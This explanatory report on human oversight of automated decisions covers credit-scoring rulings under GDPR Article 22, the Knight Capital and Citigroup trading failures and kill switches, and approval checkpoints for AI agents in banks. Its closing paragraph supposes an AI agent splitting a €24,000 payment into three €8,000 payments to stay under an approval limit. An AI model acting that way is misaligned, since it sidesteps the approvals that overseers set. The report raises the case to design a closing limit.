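The CJEU also feared a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe it to her but could not supply it, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates a score. And if a bank employee had considered the application, there might have been no solely automated decision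 at all.

The judges therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. In effect, they treated the agency's work, from the personal data to the score, as the whole decision process. No person contributes to an individual score during that process, so people are out of the loop, whatever the bank's staff do later.

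The ruling makes such scoring illegal unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the applicant never objects. The contract exception fits SCHUFA badly, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. That leaves explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. Germany has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted it was enough, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated. The CJEU left that question to them. German legislators have been working on a new legal basis, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

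### How much reliance is "strong"

After the judgment, whether a SCHUFA score is legally an automated decision depends on how heavily the lender relies on it. The same score can therefore qualify with one lender and not with another, and SCHUFA may not know how much weight a particular lender gives it.

The CJEU set no threshold for "strongly" and did not settle who has to prove it. German courts have since disagreed, as PayTechLaw reports.

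| Court | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court (May 2024) | An abstract risk that the score determines the outcome | Banned the automated scoring |
| Bamberg Regional Court (March 2025) | An inference from the score's commercial use and letters from banks | Banned the automated scoring and awarded €1,000 |
| Bayreuth Regional Court (April 2025) | A presumption of influence, which SCHUFA could rebut but didn't | Awarded €3,000 for several violations |
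| Higher Regional Courts of Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) | Specific proof that the score determined this decision | Rejected the claims |

SCHUFA announced appeals against the three rulings it lost. The higher courts can point out that the CJEU never presumed that scores determine lending in general. But their standard is hard for applicants to meet, because they have to prove how a bank reached its decision and the bank holds the evidence.

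Even with the files, a high refusal rate can overstate how much a bank relies on credit scores. Suppose a bank refuses 96 out of 100 applicants with low scores. If 60 of the 96 also earn too little to afford the loan, the bank would have refused them even with a perfect score, so the score made the difference for only 36. A better test would be to change only the score and see whether the decision changes. A bank could run this test on its own software, but an applicant cannot.

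OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden, where the administrative court ruled on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it requested a score for every application, but argued that the score was only one of many factors, including income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the judges still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient. TeamBank used a version of the score made specially for the product OQ had applied for, with the bank's own record of past defaults built in, and the judges reasoned that such a model must carry substantial weight. That is good evidence that the score mattered to TeamBank in general, though it doesn't show that OQ would have got the loan with a better one. The court allowed its ruling to be appealed.

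### What a refused applicant can find out

In a second CJEU case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information, including a score, showing that her credit standing was very good. She had not seen the negative assessment, so she could hardly challenge it.

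The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court based this on the right to contest a decision, which people can't use effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company might instead tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

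The Wiesbaden judges applied this ruling to SCHUFA. The agency must list the factors behind OQ's score in order of influence and explain how changes to her data would alter it, but it can keep its formulas secret. By then SCHUFA had announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points that consumers can add up themselves. It has also opened free online accounts where people can see their data and score at any time, according to PwC Legal.

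datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 decision in which the Austrian data protection authority separately assessed an energy supplier and a credit agency involved in the same refusal. The supplier had confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. It ruled that the credit agency, KSV1870, had made an unlawful automated decision by producing a score that led directly to the rejection. The agency had no contract with the customer, no law authorised the decision and the customer had not consented. The authority accepted the supplier's automatic screening as necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the customer too little. The agency may not provide a score for such screening of this customer unless the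 customer consents.

In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering customers with boilerplate when they asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications.

### The applicants whom no loan officer sees

A lender can also divide a decision into stages within its own business. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 applies when some stages are manual and others automated, and raises five complications. One is that a company may fully automate the decisions about some people while its staff handle everyone else's properly. Another is that it can be hard to tell which step in a chain is the decision, since any of them might count as the one that matters. An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. The problem extends beyond Europe, since many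 other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions, according to a review of the article in Jotwell.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fourth imaginary bank, Bank D. The software immediately rejects the 300 with the lowest scores. A loan officer reads the other 700 applications, and the bank sends those applicants nothing until she has decided.

| | 300 below the cut-off | 700 above the cut-off |
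|---|---|---|
| If the officer does nothing | The refusal goes out | The applicant hears nothing |
| Time to stop a wrong refusal | None | As long as she needs, though the queue grows |
| Information and authority | She never receives the file | She has the file and can grant the loan |
| Officer's position | Out of the loop | In the loop |

Bank D can truthfully advertise that a loan officer approves every loan. She is a gate if the decision process is the granting of a loan, because nobody gets money without her. But if the process runs from an application to the bank's answer, she is not in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because the process can produce an answer without her. This second process is the one that affects the 300 applicants. The manager who chose the cut-off limited in advance which applicants could reach the officer.

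The 300 refusals are solely automated decisions, and careful work on the other 700 doesn't change that. If a credit agency supplied the scores, its scoring was probably an automated decision too, because a low score always led to a refusal for these applicants.

Many of the 300 may be good customers. If they all had OQ's score of 85.96%, and this was an accurate probability of repayment, about 258 would have repaid their loans and 42 would not. Refusing everyone could still make sense for the bank. If it earns €400 on each repaid loan and loses €3,000 on each default, lending to all 300 would bring in about €103,000 and cost €126,000.

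An officer could do better than the cut-off only if the files contained something that distinguished the 258 from the 42, such as proof that an unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name.

Bank D can see which borrowers default, but it can't learn from its own results whether the people it refused would have repaid. One remedy is a monthly sample like Bank C's, in which the officer reads 30 rejected files, chosen at random, with the scores hidden. If she would have lent to ten of those applicants, the bank has a reason to reconsider the cut-off.

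A bank can get the same effect without a formal cut-off. The software might sort applications by score, highest first, and leave the officer to work down the list. If there are 1,000 applications and she reviews 700 before the rest expire overnight, the 300 with the lowest scores are never reviewed, even though she had the authority to approve them.

Her decisions on the 700 may not be entirely her own either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a recommendation often reflects smaller choices the software has already made. An officer who sees a score of 92% doesn't see which records the agency left out. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations,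 the EDPS wants organisations to presume the system is operating autonomously and to organise their oversight accordingly. This advice is about designing oversight and doesn't interpret Article 22.

### Britain's test and Europe's proposed changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act also lets companies make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

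The British wording deals with nominal human approval more directly than the Irish wording does. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". A bank could take this to mean that a decision is not automated if an employee clicks anything. Under the British test, the bank would have to explain what the employee contributed.

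The test doesn't settle what counts as the decision, though. At Bank D, the officer's involvement is meaningful for the 700 and absent for the 300, so the answer depends on whether the bank counts one lending process or 1,000 separate decisions. The Act's reference to profiling resembles the CJEU's "draws strongly", since both concern how much of the decision comes from the score. But the CJEU used reliance to bring the agency's work under Article 22, whereas the British test uses it to assess the human part of a decision. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit.

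The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, put its earlier guidance under review because of the Act, according to the ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?*. Under the same guidance, companies that involve a human still have to follow the rest of data protection law, which includes having a lawful basis for using someone's data and for any new profile they create.

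In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The campaign network EDRi, which thought the proposal would weaken a key safeguard, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise among member states had dropped the changes. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a later compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarified that a company using the exception for contracts would not have to show that only a fully automated process could do the job.

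That clarification would help Bank C, which could otherwise face the objection that automatic refusals aren't necessary because its staff could read the applications. It would do little for SCHUFA or KSV1870, which have no contract with the applicant.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start only after its members agree on their own position. The current Article 22 therefore remains in force for now. The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for credit scoring.

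### Checks at several points

The European Banking Authority writes rules for financial firms in the EU. In May 2026 its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points along the chain of AI processes, not just at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks could already automate much of their fraud detection and customer identity checks, but should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". These were interview remarks, so they indicate what supervisors will look for but don't create a new duty.

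Small errors add up along a chain. Suppose an application passes through five automated steps, which confirm the applicant's identity, read her payslips, obtain her score, work out what she can afford and set the interest rate. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors at one step don't affect the others, the share of applications with no error is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904.

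About 96 applications in 1,000 would contain at least one mistake. An officer reviewing applications at the end of the process would have to find these without knowing which step had failed. If the software misread a payslip, for example, she might see a consistent calculation based on the wrong income. If the first step wrongly rejected someone as an impostor, that application would never reach her.

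Bank D would therefore gain most from adding a check wherever the software can end an application by itself. For the 300, that is at the cut-off, where a second officer could read the files that are close to it or contain conflicting information. Adding her signature after the first officer's would not help the 300.

More checks also need more staff time, and some banks are planning for fewer staff. HSBC is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI can take over middle- and back-office work. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. If a bank adds four checkpoints but keeps the same number of officers, each file may get the same few minutes as before, split among more people.

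## Automated share trading and the kill switch

Bank D's loan officer can spend several minutes on one file, but software that trades shares can send thousands of orders in that time. The firms that run this software mostly rely on limits they set beforehand and on a way to switch it off. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had gaps in its limits and no procedure for deciding when to switch the software off. It lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading.

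### How 212 orders became millions

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to suit the number of shares on offer and sent these to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

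1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the on/off marker that had once activated Power Peg.
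4. A technician installing the new code missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had already bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order, in 397 million shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 of the companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. For 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

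From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who had understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

### What each minute cost

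Spread evenly over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the loss was

$460,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ $170,000 per second.

The table shows what an earlier stop might have saved if trades and losses had built up at a steady rate. The real rate must have varied, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

| Time until someone stops SMARS | Trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $0.9 million |
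| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 million | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |

Once the market opened at 9:30, no human could have responded fast enough to prevent all losses, because they began with the first surplus trades. A faster response could only have reduced them.

### Why staff did not stop it sooner

People were on the loop at Knight, since SMARS traded by default and staff could disconnect it. Senior employees noticed that something was wrong as the market opened, when they saw a large volume of shares piling up in an internal account.

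That account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The screen employees used to monitor the account did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

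Knight had no procedure for such an incident either. According to the SEC, Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They left SMARS trading while they tried to repair it. In one attempt, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Removing the newest code was a sensible guess, because the trouble had started on the day that code came into use. If staff had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong guess would have delayed the repair but caused no further trading losses. The SEC doesn't explain why nobody did this. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted genuine customer orders, and with no procedure to support her, an employee who did it would have had to defend the decision alone if the alarm turned out to be false.

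One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic stops that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. It corrected that system but did not broadly check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### The American market access rule

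Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such failures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The SEC adopted it in November 2010. A broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
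- reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, and orders that look like duplicates;
- let only authorised people use the trading systems;
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The thresholds and price bounds are advance limits. The immediate reports help staff use a live override, although the rule does not specify a kill switch. For after-the-fact review, the broker must assess at least once a year how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting mistake he didn't notice, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

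Brokers need automated controls for any order that enters an electronic trading system, even if a person also checks it. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allow purely manual controls only if no electronic system is involved before the trade takes place, such as when a broker on the exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades in person.

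People still choose the limits. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to explain why it chose a threshold and how it checks that the threshold remains suitable. The broker must also keep direct control over its financial limits, so a customer who hits one during the day cannot raise it herself.

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. It had lost that much every 70 seconds, on average. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

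### The European definition and RTS 6

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses the same definition. The definition excludes software that only chooses the exchange for an order or only processes completed trades, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Knight called SMARS a router, but the program also split orders into smaller ones, so it would probably have met the definition.

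In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, issued a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic even if people intervene, as long as an algorithm sets any detail of the order. A bank may be able to take a loan decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving an employee a real part in it, but on ESMA's reading a trading firm can't avoid the rules on algorithms that way. This reading gives little weight to the words "limited or no human intervention".

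*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements. Britain has kept it since leaving the EU. The table lists the requirements in order, from an algorithm's launch to the yearly review.

| When | What the firm must do | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from the live market and have a designated person authorise it | Approval gate for the algorithm |
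| Before launch | Set limits on the securities, orders, positions and trading venues | Advance limit |
| As each order leaves | Automatically block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages | Advance limit |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system until a designated employee turns it back on | Advance limit, then an approval gate |
| If the firm wants to send a blocked order anyway | Have risk managers verify it and a designated person authorise it | Approval gate |
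| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Live override |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Live override |
| After each trade | Track the firm's exposure and compare its records with those of the exchanges | After-the-fact review |
| Every year | Reassess all of these controls and test them at twice the recent peak in trading | After-the-fact review |

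Nobody has to approve an ordinary order. RTS 6 requires approval for new or substantially changed algorithms, for exceptions to the limits and for restarting a system that has shut itself down. A designated person must also review any material change to the live system beforehand. Such a review might have caught the server that Knight failed to update, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure.

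The five-second deadline covers only the alert, not the time someone needs to read it, understand it and act on it. According to a parallel EU standard for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, alerts must come as close to instantly as technically possible to be effective. If an alert at Knight had arrived after five seconds and a trader had needed another 55 to respond, SMARS would have been stopped one minute after the fault began, with a loss of about $10 million. An automatic limit could have stopped it within the first second.

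RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it. The trader understands the strategy best but may be reluctant to stop it while it seems to be making money. The risk team must not report to her and must be able to challenge her.

### What a kill switch can stop

RTS 6 calls the emergency power to cancel orders "kill functionality". ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

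A kill switch cancels orders waiting in the market, but it can't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then. The firm also has to stop the algorithm itself, or new orders will replace the cancelled ones. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for shutting down algorithms and managing the positions and orders that remain.

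### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had a person in the loop. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The screen made the mistake hard to notice. One field should have shown the true value, but its price feed was down, so the software filled in a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

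At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced the basket through Citigroup's systems. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator responsible for the soundness of banks and large investment firms, states that 65 of the warnings were *hard blocks*, which no trader could override. The rest were *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss all at once.

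| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They kept running until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion (rounded) |

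After a person had approved everything the software let them approve, automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close.

The trader was an approval gate with no deadline, since nothing would have reached the market without their clicks. They also had the authority to cancel everything and access to most of the information. But at two seconds a warning, reading all 711 would have taken almost 24 minutes. A trader who did that for every basket would get little trading done, so the design encouraged traders to click past the list. Missing the error in the confirmation box is harder to excuse, because the box showed a single number more than 3,000 times the size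 of the intended sale.

Citigroup introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket at its New York desk in 2013, but its London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million. On the day of the incident, the soft block's warning did not state the basket's value because the price data were missing. The FCA concluded that a hard block like New York's would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident.

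New York's limit was $4 billion, 69 times what the London trader meant to sell. If the same slip had produced a basket worth $3 billion, the hard block on the total would have let it through. Citigroup could set the limit lower, but then more genuine large trades would need special permission. Hard limits are good at catching absurdly large orders, but a firm still depends on a person reading the confirmation to catch smaller errors.

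### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and another desk was covering. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. They did not at first suspect a Citigroup order.

A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the incident ended. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

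The trader found the mistake after looking at a screen showing the desk's risk at 9:07 and seeing a figure growing rapidly in the wrong direction. They went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

They had time to do this because the algorithm was selling slowly. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day in line with trading volume, so in 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. An algorithm set to sell immediately would have left the trader far less to cancel. A firm that caps an algorithm's speed in advance therefore also gives people more time to override it.

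Like Knight, Citigroup had earlier warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, the firm lost $2.7 million because staff noticed too late that an exchange had rejected one half of a paired trade. The software listed alerts without ranking them by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total for the 2022 error and the weaknesses behind it.

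### Supervisors' findings in 2025 and 2026

Later reviews suggest that firms have become better at automatic limits than at the human arrangements around them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) assessed ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many blocked bad orders at the firm's own gateway. Most also had formal procedures for launching an algorithm, often starting with small trial trades.

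But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the limits, or who was allowed to operate a particular algorithm. In others, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's tests. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

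These weaknesses affect the information and authority that a live override depends on. If an alert arrives within five seconds but nobody knows who owns the algorithm, staff may spend the next few minutes finding out. The FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting evidence, followed by data requests and meetings, so its findings are better evidence of how firms had organised their controls than of how staff would perform in an emergency.

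The EU has also focused on limits. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* explains that ESMA and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 "flash crash" in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's sales. ESMA used the findings in its February 2026 briefing. The briefing covers areas where national supervisors had applied the rules differently, including pre-trade controls, testing, governance and algorithms bought from other companies, and also discusses AI in trading (ESMA, 2026). It adds guidance to RTS 6 but does not replace it.

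### Limits, approvals and the cost of stopping

Trading firms have a strong case for using automatic limits instead of human approval. A firm that continuously offers to buy and sell 500 shares might update each price once a second. If a person needed two seconds to approve an update, the firm would need 1,000 people approving updates full time. Each price would still reach the market two seconds late, and faster traders could profit from the outdated prices. The firm would probably protect itself by offering everyone worse prices.

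A limit also works the same way on a public holiday, when a team is on leave, because it takes effect without anyone having to intervene, much as automatic protection does on a power grid. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders while the trader was clicking past the warnings.

The main objection to the kill switch is that stopping trading can disturb the market. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which means other investors rely on them to find a buyer or seller quickly. If a sharp fall in prices trips the limits at several such firms, their offers to buy disappear just when many people want to sell. Prices may then fall further and trip more limits.

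A halt can also leave a firm with a half-finished trade. Suppose the firm sells a client a contract whose value rises with an index, and starts buying the underlying shares to protect itself. If a limit stops the purchases halfway, the firm loses money whenever the index rises, even though each of its orders was correct.

Firms sometimes loosen their limits for this reason. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%. That was defensible at the time, since 5% moves had become much more common. But nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

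RTS 6 takes the objection into account by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. ESMA recommends gradual procedures for the same reason. Stopping only the faulty part is often the least disruptive option. SMARS handled about 1% of trading in US shares, against about 10% for Knight as a whole, so disconnecting it alone would have removed far less trading from the market than shutting down the firm. Staff must first know which system is at fault, and Knight's staff were still searching for the source while the orders went out. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm behind every order it sends to the market.

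## AI agents in banks and the approvals they must seek

A trading algorithm repeats one kind of action, so a firm can cap the price and size of every order in advance. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, and each step may be a different kind of action. Suppose a customer complains to her bank that a shop charged her card twice. The bank's agent reads her message, finds the two payments, decides that the second was a mistake, refunds €80, updates her record and emails her.

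A person could approve the refund, since that step moves money. But if the agent opened the wrong customer's account earlier, the refund may look correct for that account. Having a person approve the account search would catch this mistake but not a later one, such as an email sent to the wrong address.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. Small errors add up, as they do along a chain of automated loan checks. If a run has 200 independent steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, about 18 runs in 100 will contain at least one error, though many of these errors might be harmless. If a person spent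 30 seconds approving each step, one run would take her 100 minutes, probably longer than resolving the complaint herself.

The bank could ask her to approve the agent's plan instead. But the FSB points out that agents can change their objectives in response to what they find, so the agent may carry out a different plan from the one she approved. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as banks use more agents, and expects that some banks will need a second AI system to detect the first one's errors.

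### Approving the rule but not the payment

One large international bank in the FSB draft uses an agent to look for new kinds of fraud, and its staff approve what the agent produces but not the steps it takes. The bank's engineers built the agent in three months. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, online payments and its digital banking channels.

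1. The agent finds a suspicious pattern and assesses how serious it is.
2. It analyses the context and proposes a rule for detecting similar payments.
3. The bank's fraud analysts review the rule and decide whether to approve it.
4. If they approve it, the bank applies the rule to its payments, which number in the millions every day.

The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the fall may have other causes, such as criminals moving to other banks. The FSB gives no figure for legitimate payments that the rules caught by mistake.

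The FSB describes the analysts as "human-in-the-loop", which is accurate for the rules they approve, but the term does not describe what happens to a payment that matches a rule. Suppose that after a wave of scams, an analyst approves a rule that blocks any first payment of more than €900 to an account less than a week old. If a student then tries to pay a €1,000 deposit to a landlord who has just opened an account, the software blocks the payment at once.

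| | The new rule | The student's payment |
|---|---|---|
| If the analyst does nothing | The rule stays out of use | The software blocks the payment |
| Time to intervene | As long as she needs, though the scams continue | None |
| Information and authority | She sees the pattern and can reject the rule | Nobody tells her about the payment |
| Analyst's position | In the loop | Out of the loop |

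If the rule blocks 100 payments a day and 40 of them are legitimate, it will block 3,000 payments in 30 days, including 1,200 legitimate ones. An analyst who spent an hour on the rule would have spent an average of 1.2 seconds per blocked payment, the same as Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. Her time was better used than theirs, because she was judging a pattern and had the evidence to do so, while they were supposed to judge individual patients. But her work doesn't help the student, who needs someone at the bank to look at his payment and release it.

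A rule could also trigger a warning instead of blocking the payment. The bank sends thousands of fraud warnings a day through its app. If the student can read the warning and confirm the payment, the human in the loop is the customer. This works well for the student because he knows his landlord, but it works badly for someone whom a scammer has already convinced.

### Singapore's matrix

The second edition of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) gives organisations a simple way to choose a level of control. They use a matrix to rate a decision by the probability and severity of harm, then decide whether a person should be in, over or out of the loop. "Over the loop" corresponds to "on the loop" in this report. An online shop that recommends groceries can leave people out of the loop, since a bad suggestion does little harm.

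The matrix suits a system that makes one kind of decision, but an agent's run may include steps that belong in different parts of the matrix. In the complaint about the double charge, looking up a payment is almost harmless. A mistaken refund of €80 is fairly likely and not very serious, whereas sending a customer's bank statements to a stranger is unlikely but much more serious. If the bank rates the whole run by its most dangerous step, a person has to approve every step, but if it averages the ratings, the dangerous step may go ahead without approval.

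Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, addresses this at the level of individual actions. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access and define checkpoints at which it needs a person's approval, for example before a high-stakes or irreversible action. Both frameworks are voluntary and apply to all industries, so a bank still has to work out which of its own actions need approval.

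### Six kinds of oversight and a list of triggers

The FSB draft lists six common forms of human oversight. The last column translates them into the terms used for the other cases.

| FSB's term | What people do | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision, such as one on a health insurance claim | Approval gate |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically, or only where necessary | Live override if they can act in time, otherwise after-the-fact review |
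| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors the system | The same, but software does the noticing |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its guardrails | Advance limits |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict what it does | Live override |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from customers | After-the-fact review |

The FSB's example of a human on the loop is a customer service chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. The software therefore determines which conversations staff see. A customer who politely accepts a wrong answer about her mortgage would not set off the alert.

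The FSB recommends "human-in-command" for agents, combined with approval at certain checkpoints. The draft suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task. Payments above a certain value might need approval from one or two people. A bank could also keep agents out of its payment systems, so that an employee has to make each payment.

If an agent needs approval only for payments above a set value, it can split a large payment into smaller ones that need no approval. Suppose the limit is €10,000 and the agent has to settle a supplier's invoice for €24,000 by Friday. It could make three payments of €8,000 without anybody's approval. It may do so because this is the quickest way to meet the deadline, without trying to avoid its supervisors. A second limit on the total paid to one supplier in a week would close this gap, much as an insulin pump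 needs a limit on recent insulin as well as on each dose.

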